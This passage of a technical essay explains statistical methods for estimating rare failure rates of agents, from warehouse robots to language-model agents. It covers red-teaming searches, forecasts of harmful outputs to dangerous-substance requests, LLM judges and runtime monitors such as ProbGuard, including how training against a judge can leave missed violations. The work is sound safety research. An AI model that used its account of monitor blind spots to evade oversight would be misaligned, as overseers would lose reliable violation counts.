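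They tested two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The table gives the number of episodes needed to find a failure, as a median over five agents, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
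|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the failure rate, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The search needed 198 times fewer episodes for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate needed only 14 and 34 times fewer, because an estimate has to include all the common ways of failing, while a search can stop at the first failure. Uesato and colleagues also show that the fastest possible search repeatedly tests the single worst starting condition, which would give no information about failures from other starting conditions.

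Finding a failure also does not show how often it will happen. If a search shows that the robot hits people who crouch behind a pallet in the dark, the operator still needs to know whether this situation arises once in 1,000 trips or once in ten million. Eshra and colleagues make the same point about automated searches for prompts that make language models misbehave. These searches find severe failures but do not estimate how probable they are. Finding a failure is still useful because engineers can fix it however often it occurs. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, since it may have looked in the wrong places.

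The 2018 method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures. If training removed the old failures but created a new one, the predictor would have no examples of it. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million plain episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. When no such reference is available, they suggest running plain tests alongside the guided ones and using the plain estimate if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it would still miss a new kind of failure that is too rare to appear in the plain tests.

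Feng and colleagues took the idea further for self-driving cars in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. They trained the simulated drivers around the car to make dangerous manoeuvres when these mattered most, and used importance weights to recover the natural crash rate. To counter the curse of rarity, their method, dense reinforcement learning, deleted uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving tests.

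More recent work also generates difficult situations, but uses them for training. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) trained an agent and recorded 1,000 episodes. They used a neural network to compress its observations into a small set of numbers, then drew a strict and a loose boundary around the safe region. The agent trained further from starting points likely to lead to states between the two boundaries. The upper bound on the probability of a violation fell from 41% to 18% for a simulated four-legged robot and from 48% to 15% for an agent balancing a pole on a cart. After ordinary further training, the bounds were 45% and 43%.

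These bounds are far from one in a million, and 1,000 episodes were too few to bring them close. Establishing such a bound by simple counting, at the paper's confidence level of 99.9%, would take 6.9 million episodes without an unsafe outcome. The policy also changed between the two measurements, so part of the improvement may come from safer behaviour and part from a tighter estimate. The method is therefore better suited to improving a policy than to measuring the risk of a finished one.

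### Counting near misses

An operator who cannot simulate collisions realistically can count near misses on real trips. Suppose the robot has a near miss in 1% of its trips, and one near miss in 10,000 turns into a collision. This gives a collision risk of one in a million per trip. 10,000 trips are enough to measure the near-miss rate with a relative error of 10%.

The fraction of near misses that become collisions is harder to estimate, because measuring it directly would again take about 100 million trips. The operator has to take the ratio from older robots or other sites and assume that it still applies. A new policy can easily change it. If the robot learns to pass people closely but brakes reliably, near misses become more common while collisions become rarer.

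Risk estimates based on near misses also depend on how a near miss is defined. Traffic researchers often use time to collision, the time until contact if both parties keep their speed and direction. *Simulating the Unseen* explains that values near zero clearly indicate danger, but values between about 1 and 2.5 seconds have no agreed meaning. Many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely, and the link between near-miss counts and crash counts varies with the place and the threshold. The paper concludes that such measures can rank encounters by severity but cannot reliably give an absolute risk.

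The paper nevertheless recommends learning from near misses because they are far more common than crashes. A large American study that recorded ordinary driving captured only one or two thousand crashes in millions of miles, most of them minor. The paper proposes adding an event to the training data when a model estimates a high enough probability that it could have ended in a crash. This can improve a model that is already roughly right, but a model that underestimates some danger will also leave out the near misses that would have corrected it.

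The operator can test the assumed ratio on fleets that have had enough collisions to measure it. If the number of collisions per near miss is similar across several warehouses and policies, the operator can reasonably use it for the new robot. If it varies tenfold between fleets, the new robot's estimated risk is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

### Extending the upper tail

If the robot records its smallest distance from a person on every trip, the operator can grade near misses by distance and see how quickly they become rarer as the distance shrinks. Suppose the robot comes within 40 centimetres on 1% of trips, within 30 on 0.1% and within 20 on 0.01%. Each 10-centimetre reduction in distance makes a pass ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the robot comes within 10 centimetres once in 100,000 trips and makes contact once in a million.

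Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some support for such extrapolation. For many distributions, the share S of cases above a high score τ approximately follows

$$\log S(\tau) \approx a\,\tau + b$$

which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But the line may bend beyond the data. If the robot has an emergency brake that acts only below 15 centimetres, contact could be much rarer than one in a million. If its distance sensor stops working below 15 centimetres, contact could be much more common. The passes at 20 centimetres or more look the same in both cases.

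Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this approach to language models. A developer may test a few hundred prompts before release, while users later send billions. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the probability p that each test prompt produces a harmful output, which can be above zero even if no test output was harmful. They converted it to a score,

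$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

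In the main tests, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability that four versions of Claude would give a specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were much further off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

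Those tests used the same kind of prompts for fitting and checking, and the larger sets were at most about 1,000 times as large as the smaller ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study what happens when the kind of prompt changes, as is likely when people adapt their attacks to a model.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models. Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to the assumptions that the tail is straight and that the test prompts include every kind of prompt that will produce the highest scores. A missing kind of prompt makes the forecast too low, although random noise usually makes it too high.

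They built a reinforcement-learning example in which a small test set is likely to miss the dangerous cases. An agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A test set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of containing no such layout, while a set of 1,920 contains about three on average. A line fitted to the scores from trap-free layouts gives no information about layouts with traps. The warehouse operator has the same problem if the only data about a robot that will sometimes meet a forklift come from close passes in ordinary aisles.

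Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the agent until the forecast becomes accurate. In the grid, this lowered the worst losses and reduced the forecast's squared error 14-fold, about as much as further ordinary training did. Their method normally blocks changes that would make the agent riskier. Without that precaution, a language model trained to guard a password became easier to forecast, but its highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method changes the policy, so it cannot help an operator who has to measure the existing one.

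The operator can test the straight-line assumption by fitting the line to a small part of the data and predicting the extremes in the rest. Angell and colleagues ran a related test on 7,725 reworded harmful questions, using 30% to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and found good agreement. This was an easy test, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large and the random split put versions of the same question in both sets. Using 1,000 trips to predict the extremes in 100,000 is a harder test, but a forecast for 100 million trips still goes a thousand times further than that test.

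### Testing estimates against known answers

Researchers can compare these methods on events whose true probability they have established through extensive computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) did this with small language models, where the event was the model choosing a particular next word and its probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no input that made the model choose the word, so its estimate was exactly zero.

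One method applies splitting to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. It assumes that these numbers follow a particular distribution, and its estimate is biased if they don't. An older method treats components of the activations as independent, which tends to make its estimates too high.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did better than the older method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it usually erred by overestimating. An operator deciding whether a robot may work near people might reasonably prefer the older, more cautious method, but an engineer deciding which of two faults to fix first needs the more accurate one.

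The warehouse operator can run a similar test by making the robot worse on purpose. If the simulated robot brakes half a second late, its risk might rise to one in 1,000, which the operator could measure to within about 10% by simulating 100,000 trips. A method whose estimate for the slow-braking robot doesn't match this measurement should not be trusted to estimate a risk of one in a million. A match is only partial evidence that the method works for the normal robot, whose collisions may mainly have causes other than late braking.

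## Deciding whether a changed policy may be used

Suppose the warehouse robot has used one policy for months, and a test has shown that the policy's risk is within the limit of 0.1% per trip. Training has since produced other policies that deliver faster. The operator has thousands of recorded trips, nearly all under the old policy, and must decide whether a new policy may replace it. Testing a new policy would take at least 2,995 trips without a collision, and a bad policy could injure someone during those trips.

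### Reweighting old trips

If both policies choose their actions partly at random, the operator can estimate the new policy's risk from the recorded trips with importance weights, as in training with a violation-seeking policy. For each step of a trip, the operator divides the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action by the old policy's probability of choosing it. The trip's weight is the product of these ratios over all 200 steps. People move and the floor grips in the same way under both policies, so these factors do not affect the weight.

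Suppose 1,000 old trips include two collisions, one with a weight of 0.5 and one with a weight of 12. The estimated risk of the new policy is (0.5 + 12)/1,000, or 1.25%, and the second collision accounts for 96% of it. If the robot had missed the shelf by a centimetre on that trip, the estimate would have been 0.05%, half the limit.

A small change in policy can produce a weight of 12. If the new policy makes each of the 200 recorded actions 1.25% more probable, the ratios multiply to 12. In a 2026 article for *ERCIM News*, Bongers calls this problem the curse of horizon, meaning that the overlap between two policies can shrink exponentially as tasks get longer. Suppose both policies draw a steering angle from a normal distribution at each of 200 steps. If the new policy's average angle differs by a tenth of a standard deviation, 1,000 old trips carry about as much information as 135 new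 ones. If it differs by a fifth, they carry less information than one new trip.

If the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, the weights are undefined. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) notes that estimation is then impossible in general. The operator can check for this problem by averaging the weights of all trips, with or without a collision. The average should be close to 1, and a much lower value suggests that the new policy often does things that are rare or absent in the old data.

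### Choosing among candidates

Choosing the safest-looking of several candidate policies biases the estimate of its risk downward. Suppose training has produced 20 policies, each with a true risk of 0.2%, and each makes 1,000 test trips. A single policy has a 13.5% chance of finishing without a collision. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.865²⁰, or about 94.5%, so the operator will almost always find a policy with an observed violation rate of zero, even though all 20 have twice the permitted risk.

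Confidence bounds have the same problem. A policy just above the limit has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trips without a collision, but among 20 such policies, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of candidates, which leaves 0.25% for each. Each candidate then needs ln 0.0025 / ln 0.999, or 5,989, clean trips, for a total of almost 120,000 for all 20.

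Using the short tests only to pick the most promising policy, and then testing that policy on 2,995 new trips, requires fewer trips in total, about 23,000. Luck in the short tests does not affect the results on new trips, so if the chosen policy's true risk is 0.2%, it has only a 0.25% chance of passing the new test.

The bias is harder to notice when the operator compares candidates on reweighted data. As Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control*, picking the most ambitious policy that still looks safe tends to select one whose risk has been underestimated. Suppose the old data contain one collision, which happened after a sharp left turn at one of the docks. If a candidate rarely turns left there, the reweighting gives that trip very little weight, and the candidate appears safe even if it drives recklessly everywhere else. A program that compares thousands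 of candidates on the same records will probably find one like this.

### Returning no policy

Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a framework for learning algorithms with safety guarantees. The user defines the undesirable behaviour, and the designer has to build an algorithm that is unlikely to return a solution that exhibits it. With A(D) for the policy that algorithm A returns from data D, and δ for the risk limit, the requirement might be

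$$P\big(\rho(A(D))\le\delta\big)\ge 0.95$$

The algorithm may also return no policy, which counts as meeting the requirement. Such algorithms are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

A typical Seldonian algorithm trains and selects a candidate on one part of the data, then uses the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's risk. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm reports that it found no solution, and the operator keeps the old policy. The 95% confidence level applies to a single test. If the operator keeps training new candidates and testing them on the same held-out data until one passes, the selection bias returns.

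Refusals may be frequent. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on the framework, acknowledges that strictly Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical. One reason is that, like Li and colleagues' proof, they often use inequalities that don't give tighter bounds when collisions are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice, needs about 1.5 million collision-free trips to show a risk of at most 0.1%, while an exact count needs 2,995. If importance weights can reach 12, Hoeffding's inequality needs 144 times as many trips.

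The 2017 paper therefore favours "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms, which keep the probability of undesirable behaviour only approximately within its limit. The approximation can be very poor for rare events. For instance, a policy would pass a test based on the textbook standard-error formula after ten trips without an incident.

### Limiting the change to what the data support

A refusal leaves the operator with the old policy even if a smaller change would have been safe. Prinster and colleagues' method, conformal policy control, looks for the largest change that the old data can support. It starts from a safe policy and a new one trained for reward, and mixes them by capping how much more probable any action may become:

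$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the situation, a is the action and β is the cap. The probabilities are then scaled to add up to 1. A very small β gives the old policy, and a very large β gives the new one.

Suppose the robot chooses a top speed once, before each trip. The old policy chooses fast in 5% of trips, medium in 25% and slow in 70%. The new policy chooses fast in 60%, medium in 30% and slow in 10%. The operator does not know the true risks, which are 0.4% for fast, 0.05% for medium and 0.02% for slow.

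| Cap β | Fast | Medium | Slow | True risk | Clean old trips needed (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (old policy) | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.047% | 999 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 25% | 0.086% | 2,500 |
| 1.5 | 16% | 63% | 21% | 0.099% | 3,150 |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.114% | 4,000 |
| 12 (new policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.257% | 12,000 |

To choose β, the method uses calibration trips made under the old policy that played no part in training the new one. For each β, it gives every trip a weight w_i, the ratio of its speed's probability under the mixed policy to that under the old one. It then checks whether

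$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i+w_{\max}}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\le\delta$$

where c_i is 1 for a trip with a collision and 0 otherwise. The extra term w_max stands for the next trip, whose outcome nobody knows yet. The method treats it as a collision with the largest possible weight. The last column of the table follows from this formula, since even without a recorded collision, the calibration trips have to outweigh the imagined one by 999 to 1.

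The search begins with the smallest β, which gives the most cautious policy, and stops at the first value that fails. Every policy on the grid that is more cautious than the chosen one has therefore also passed. The estimated risk may go up and down as β grows, so a search over all values could pick a less cautious policy that passed by luck.

Suppose the operator has 20,000 old trips: 1,000 at fast speed with four collisions, 5,000 at medium speed with two, and 14,000 at slow speed with three. The search stops at a β of about 1.3. The robot may then drive fast in 14% of trips, almost three times as often as before, and the true risk is 0.092%.

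The robot now has to draw its speed from the mixed policy. With three speeds, a program can calculate the probabilities directly, but this is impossible when an action is a long text or a protein sequence, because there are too many to add up. Prinster and colleagues therefore use rejection sampling. The new policy proposes an action, and the program accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}\right)$$

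and otherwise asks for another. At β = 2, it accepts one fast proposal in six and all the others, so it needs two proposals per trip on average. When β is small, it is usually more efficient to let the old policy propose.

### What the guarantee covers

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected cost C of the next decision satisfies

$$E[C]\le\delta+\max(\delta,\,B-\delta)\,\epsilon$$

where B is the highest possible cost, which is 1 for a collision. The term ε measures stability. It limits how much β changes on average, as a share of its value, when one calibration trip is replaced by another.

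At a limit of 0.1%, the added term is almost equal to ε, so ε must be below 0.01% to keep the excess within a tenth of the limit. This is hard when collisions are rare. In the example, one more fast collision would lower β from 1.3 to about 0.8, and one fewer would raise it to about 1.7, where the true risk is 0.106%. Even if only one replacement in 1,000 changes β as much as one more fast collision would, the guaranteed limit rises by about 0.06 percentage points.

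The theorem also assumes that the old policy meets the limit, that each policy gives some probability to every action the other can take, and that even the smallest β passes the check. The program must be able to compute the action probabilities. For data from several earlier policies, the exact weights take too long to calculate, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover.

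The distribution of situations in which the agent acts must also stay the same. This condition holds if the robot chooses a speed once per trip and the orders stay similar. It fails if the robot applies the method separately at each of 200 steps, as does Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for single decisions.

The guarantee applies to the average risk across possible sets of calibration data. That average could be 0.1% even if 5% of data sets led to a policy with a 1.05% risk and the other 95% led to one with a 0.05% risk. A Seldonian algorithm limits how often the riskier policy results. However, Prinster and colleagues point out that their method can make an unsafe policy usable by restraining it, while a Seldonian algorithm can only certify the solution it returns.

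Their first experiment tested the search rule without changing a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, answered about 4,850 medical questions, and another model split the answers into separate claims. A filter then removed claims with low confidence scores. The method set the filter's threshold to keep the average share of false claims within a chosen limit, and the experiment tested limits from 0.5% to 10%. That share can rise as the filter gets stricter. For example, if one of four claims is false and the filter removes two true ones, the share rises from 25% to 50%. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share stayed within every limit. The method kept at least as many true claims as either of two alternatives, and often many more.

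The second experiment did control a policy, which chose records for a prediction program to learn from. The three data sets covered robot-arm movements, noise from aircraft wings and the use of medical care. The program started with 48 records, only about ten of which were used for calibration, and added ten more one at a time. The policy favored records with uncertain predictions, which an artificial rule often marked as forbidden. The method held the rate of forbidden choices to the 20% limit while prediction errors fell. In some cases, the errors were lower than without the limit.

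In the third, a small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols in a task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Strings that broke certain rules were worthless, and without control more than 80% of the proposals soon broke them. Control let the operator set that share directly. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

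These limits are far looser than the warehouse's, and a violation cost only a false claim, a noisier measurement or a wasted trial.

### A bound for every nearby policy

The ratio between two policies can also limit the new one's risk without any reweighting. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, require that at every step, no action becomes more than r times as probable as under the old policy. A given trip of T steps then becomes at most r^T times as probable. Adding up all the trips that end in a collision gives

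$$\rho_{\text{new}}\le r^{T}\rho_{\text{old}}$$

This covers every policy within the ratio at once, so the operator can choose among thousands of them without correcting for selection. It also applies while the policy is still learning. At each step, Cloete and colleagues' method replaces the action distribution that the learning policy proposes with the closest permitted one.

The exponent makes the bound very loose for long tasks. Suppose about 15,000 clean trips have shown that the old policy's risk is at most 0.02%. The new policy may then have up to five times that risk. With T = 200, r²⁰⁰ must not exceed 5, so r must not exceed 1.008. If the old policy takes an action with a probability of 10%, the new policy may raise that probability to only 10.08%. For a speed chosen once per trip, T is 1 and r can be as high as 5.

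Cloete and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in time without entering a hazard. To keep the exponent small, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and cut the episodes to 21 steps. About 10,000 runs gave an upper bound of 0.9% for the old policy's risk of failing. At r = 1.12, the formula's bound on the new policy's risk was 10%, and the robot reached the goal about 2% sooner. The bound reached 100% at around r = 1.25.

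The policies were much safer than that. Upper bounds computed from 1,000 test runs at each setting stayed near 2.5% over the same range. A policy trained under the restriction remained at 2.5% at r = 100 and reached the goal 14% sooner than the old policy. Another policy, trained to drive straight at the goal and restricted only afterwards, failed far more often at r = 100. Because policies with the same ratio can have very different risks, the formula must cover the worst case, in which the whole change in the policy makes violations more likely.

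### Checking results during a test

Eventually the operator will try the new policy on the robot and will want to check the results as they come in. An ordinary 95% confidence bound assumes that the number of trips was fixed in advance. If the test continues until the result looks good, each check is another chance for it to look good by luck.

Suppose the operator plans to accept a policy after 2,995 trips without a collision. If there is a collision, the operator extends the test to 4,740 trips and allows one collision. If the policy fails that test too, the operator extends it to 6,290 trips and allows two. A policy with a collision risk of exactly 0.1% per trip would have a 5% chance of passing each test alone, but a 9.4% chance of passing when the tests are used in sequence. If the operator were willing to keep extending the test forever, the policy would be certain to pass eventually.

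A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each number of trips, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. The operator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason.

One way to build such a sequence is to keep a running score. The score starts at 1. After each trip, the operator multiplies it by the probability of the outcome at a hoped-for risk, say 0.02%, divided by its probability at the limit of 0.1%:

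$$S \leftarrow S\times\begin{cases}0.9998/0.999 & \text{after a clean trip}\\ 0.0002/0.001 & \text{after a collision}\end{cases}$$

If the true risk is 0.1% or more, the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, by an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. The operator can check the score after every trip and accept the policy as soon as it reaches 20. Running the same test against every other possible limit gives the full confidence sequence, which consists of the values not yet ruled out.

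If no collision occurs, the score reaches 20 after 3,743 trips, 25% more trips than the fixed test needs. A collision does not end the test, but it divides the score by five, and it takes about 2,010 trips without a collision to make up the loss. A policy with a risk of 0.02% is certain to pass eventually and needs about 6,300 trips on average. The fixed test that allows two collisions takes about as many trips but rejects such a policy 13% of the time.

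Confidence sequences also exist for reweighted data. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) builds them from similar scores for tasks in which each decision stands alone, and they are valid for any number of decisions under minimal assumptions. Bongers extends the idea to tasks with many steps, using the example of a player who has records of a friend's games on a grid and wants to know whether another strategy would do better. Ordinary confidence intervals become invalid if the player collects more games and checks again whenever the two intervals overlap.

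In his experiment on the grid game, the ordinary interval missed the true value at several sample sizes. He repeated the experiment many times and tracked the share of runs in which each method had missed the true value at least once so far. This share stayed within the permitted error rate for the confidence sequence but exceeded it for the ordinary interval. The article shows these results only as curves, from a study still in progress.

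Bongers's guarantee is also approximate and becomes accurate only with large samples. When collisions are rare, the sample must contain many of them, so 10,000 trips with three collisions may still be too few. The curse of horizon remains, because a confidence sequence shows how uncertain a reweighted estimate is but does not make it more precise.

### When to withdraw a policy

Once a policy is in use, the operator can keep a score in the opposite direction by comparing a risk of 0.5% with the limit of 0.1%. Each collision multiplies this score by five, and each clean trip lowers it by 0.4%. If the alarm is set to go off when the score reaches 20, it does so after two collisions in the first 57 trips or three in the first 459. As long as the risk stays within the limit, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%. If the risk is 0.5% from the start, the alarm goes off after an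 average of between 740 and 1,140 trips, and by then the robot has had about four to six collisions.

This score works less well if the fault develops later. After 10,000 trips at a risk of 0.05%, the score is typically so low that if the risk rose to 0.5%, it would take more than 8,000 further trips to trigger the alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors the average risk since the start, which also responds slowly. In this example, the average itself would not pass 0.1% until 1,250 trips after the change.

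Tests designed for sudden changes therefore compare recent data with earlier data. The method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) detects a harmful change sooner when the change raises the average loss by more. The operator could also restart the score every week, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a monitor should ignore changes in the data that do not make a model perform much worse. For instance, new floor markings may alter every image from a robot's camera without causing any collisions. A monitor that reacted to the changed images would take the robot out of service unnecessarily.

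The operator can reasonably withdraw a policy on weaker evidence than it required to approve it. If going back to the old policy only slows deliveries, a false alarm does much less harm than another collision. If the alarm threshold were lowered from 20 to 5, two collisions within roughly the first 400 trips would trigger the alarm, but the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 20%.

A policy may need to be withdrawn even if the robot has had no collisions. If the warehouse installs new shelves that hide people from the robot's camera, its earlier trips no longer represent the conditions it works in. Importance weights cannot correct for this, because they account only for changes in the policy. Going back to the old policy may not help either, since its test also predates the shelves. The robot may have to drive slowly or stay parked until one of the policies passes a new test.

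## Applying risk estimates to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a text-generating model that can use tools. It writes commands, and a surrounding program carries them out by opening a web page, running code or sending a message. An episode is one run of a task, and the policy is the trained model together with its instructions and tools. An operator can set the same kind of limit as for the warehouse robot, for example that at most one run in 1,000 may include an unauthorised action.

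Violations by language-model agents can be counted in the same way as those by other agents, but the counts are less reliable. An agent can write any command, so nobody can list the dangerous ones in advance. No sensor registers a violation, so someone has to read the record of the run and decide whether the agent exceeded its instructions. Because the records are long and numerous, another language model often does this. Developers also measure violations in tests that may differ greatly from ordinary use.

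### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose 0.1% of runs contain a violation. A judge, here a second language model, catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the safe runs. The share of runs it flags is

$$f = 0.001\times 0.9 + 0.999\times 0.01 \approx 1.09\%$$

or almost 11 times the true rate. In 10,000 runs the judge raises about 109 flags. Nine are correct and 100 are false, so about 92% of its flags are false.

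If the operator knows the judge's catch rate s and false-alarm rate b, a standard formula from medical testing recovers the true rate:

$$p = \frac{f-b}{s-b} = \frac{0.01089-0.01}{0.9-0.01} = 0.1\%$$

The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small mistake in b can ruin the result. This table shows what happens if the operator assumes a false-alarm rate of 1% and the actual rate is slightly different:

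| Actual false-alarm rate | Share of runs flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.99% | −0.01% |
| 1.0% | 1.09% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | 1.19% | 0.21% |

The operator can measure the false-alarm rate by running the judge on cases that people have confirmed as safe. With 10,000 such cases, the typical error is 0.1 percentage points, the same as the difference between two rows of the table. Reducing this error to 0.01 points takes about a million cases. An error in the catch rate matters much less. If the judge catches only 80% of violations, the corrected estimate is 0.089% instead of 0.1%.

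Having people read the flagged runs is usually better. They would confirm about nine violations among the 109 flags, and dividing nine by the catch rate gives an estimate of ten violations in 10,000 runs. False alarms no longer distort this estimate, but with only nine confirmed violations its relative error is still about 33%. The catch rate is hard to check because the 9,891 unflagged runs contain only about one missed violation, so a random sample of 500 of them has a 5% chance of including it.

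Both of the judge's error rates can also change with the tasks. A judge tested on office work may raise far more false alarms on security research, where legitimate commands look suspicious. Training can also change the catch rate. If a developer penalises every flagged violation until none remain, the one violation in ten that the judge misses may survive. The corrected estimate would then be zero, while the true rate would be 0.01%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable such judges are, but it cannot provide examples of violations that nobody has recognised yet.

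### Predicting a violation during a run

A judge that reads finished runs cannot prevent the violations it finds. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that a run will stay safe while the agent is still working. In one example, a household agent may leave a lit stove unattended for at most 10 minutes. No single action breaks this rule, because the danger grows while the agent is doing something harmless elsewhere.

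The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no questions. For the stove, the questions are whether it is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the agent has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a symbolic state. A program counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. For example, 31 of the 184 moves (about 17%) from the state with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen led to the stove being on.

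Recorded runs miss some moves that could happen, so the program adds a small number α to every count:

$$\hat P(s_j\mid s_i)=\frac{n_{ij}+\alpha}{n_i+k_i\,\alpha}$$

Here n_ij is the number of moves from state i to state j, n_i is the total number of moves from state i, and k_i is the number of possible next states. Wang and colleagues set α to 1. This is a sensible precaution when risks are high, but it has a large effect when they are low. With 100 recorded moves from a state and three possible next states, a move into danger that nobody has observed gets a probability of about 1%. Bringing that below 0.1% takes nearly 1,000 recorded moves from the same state.

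From these probabilities, the monitor computes the chance of never reaching an unsafe state. It uses the same recursion as an undiscounted safety critic:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\,P_{\text{safe}}(s')$$

with a value of 0 in unsafe states and 1 once the task has ended safely. Suppose an agent in the kitchen turns the stove off with probability 80% and otherwise leaves the room with the stove on. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 75% and otherwise breaks the rule. Solving the two equations gives a 94% chance of staying safe while the agent is in the kitchen and 71% once it has left.

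The monitor intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold θ. With θ at 0.9, it would intervene as soon as the agent left the kitchen, but with θ at 0.7 it would intervene only after the agent had broken the rule. It can halt the run or re-prompt the agent, which means adding a warning to the agent's instructions. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. The agent still chooses its next action, so re-prompting relies on it to respond sensibly.

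Wang and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model. They learned the probabilities for each task from 30 recorded runs. The last column of the table divides the fall in unsafe runs by the fall in completed tasks:

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Unsafe runs avoided per completed task lost |
|---|---|---|---|
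| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Halt, 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 0.8 |
| Halt, 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 0.9 |
| Halt, 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 1.1 |
| Halt, 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 1.1 |
| Re-prompt, 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 2.3 |

The strictest halting rule reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten. Re-prompting was a much better trade-off, reducing unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while keeping 80.4% of the completed tasks. It still left one run in seven unsafe, so it could be one of several safeguards but not the only one where a violation could injure someone.

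They also tried the monitor on Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, in a simulator. Apollo combines neural networks with rules that people wrote and does not use a language model, so these results show that the method carries over to other kinds of agent. In all seven scenarios the monitor raised an alarm before the car hit something or broke a traffic law. The amount of warning varied widely:

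| Threshold | Warning before the violation | Safe drives with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, has little practical value because at that threshold the monitor raised an alarm on every safe drive. At 0.3, the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. In three scenarios, an earlier predictor, REDriver, gave no advance warning at its lowest threshold, while Wang and colleagues' monitor gave warnings of 15.84, 13.41 and 0.01 seconds.

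The predicted probabilities are rough. In a left-turn scenario, the model estimated the risk of a collision at 47% for a slow car with a clear road and at 57% when another vehicle had priority. The paper describes such figures as well calibrated, but with 30 recorded drives, a share near 50% has a typical error of about 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the 10-point difference between the two estimates.

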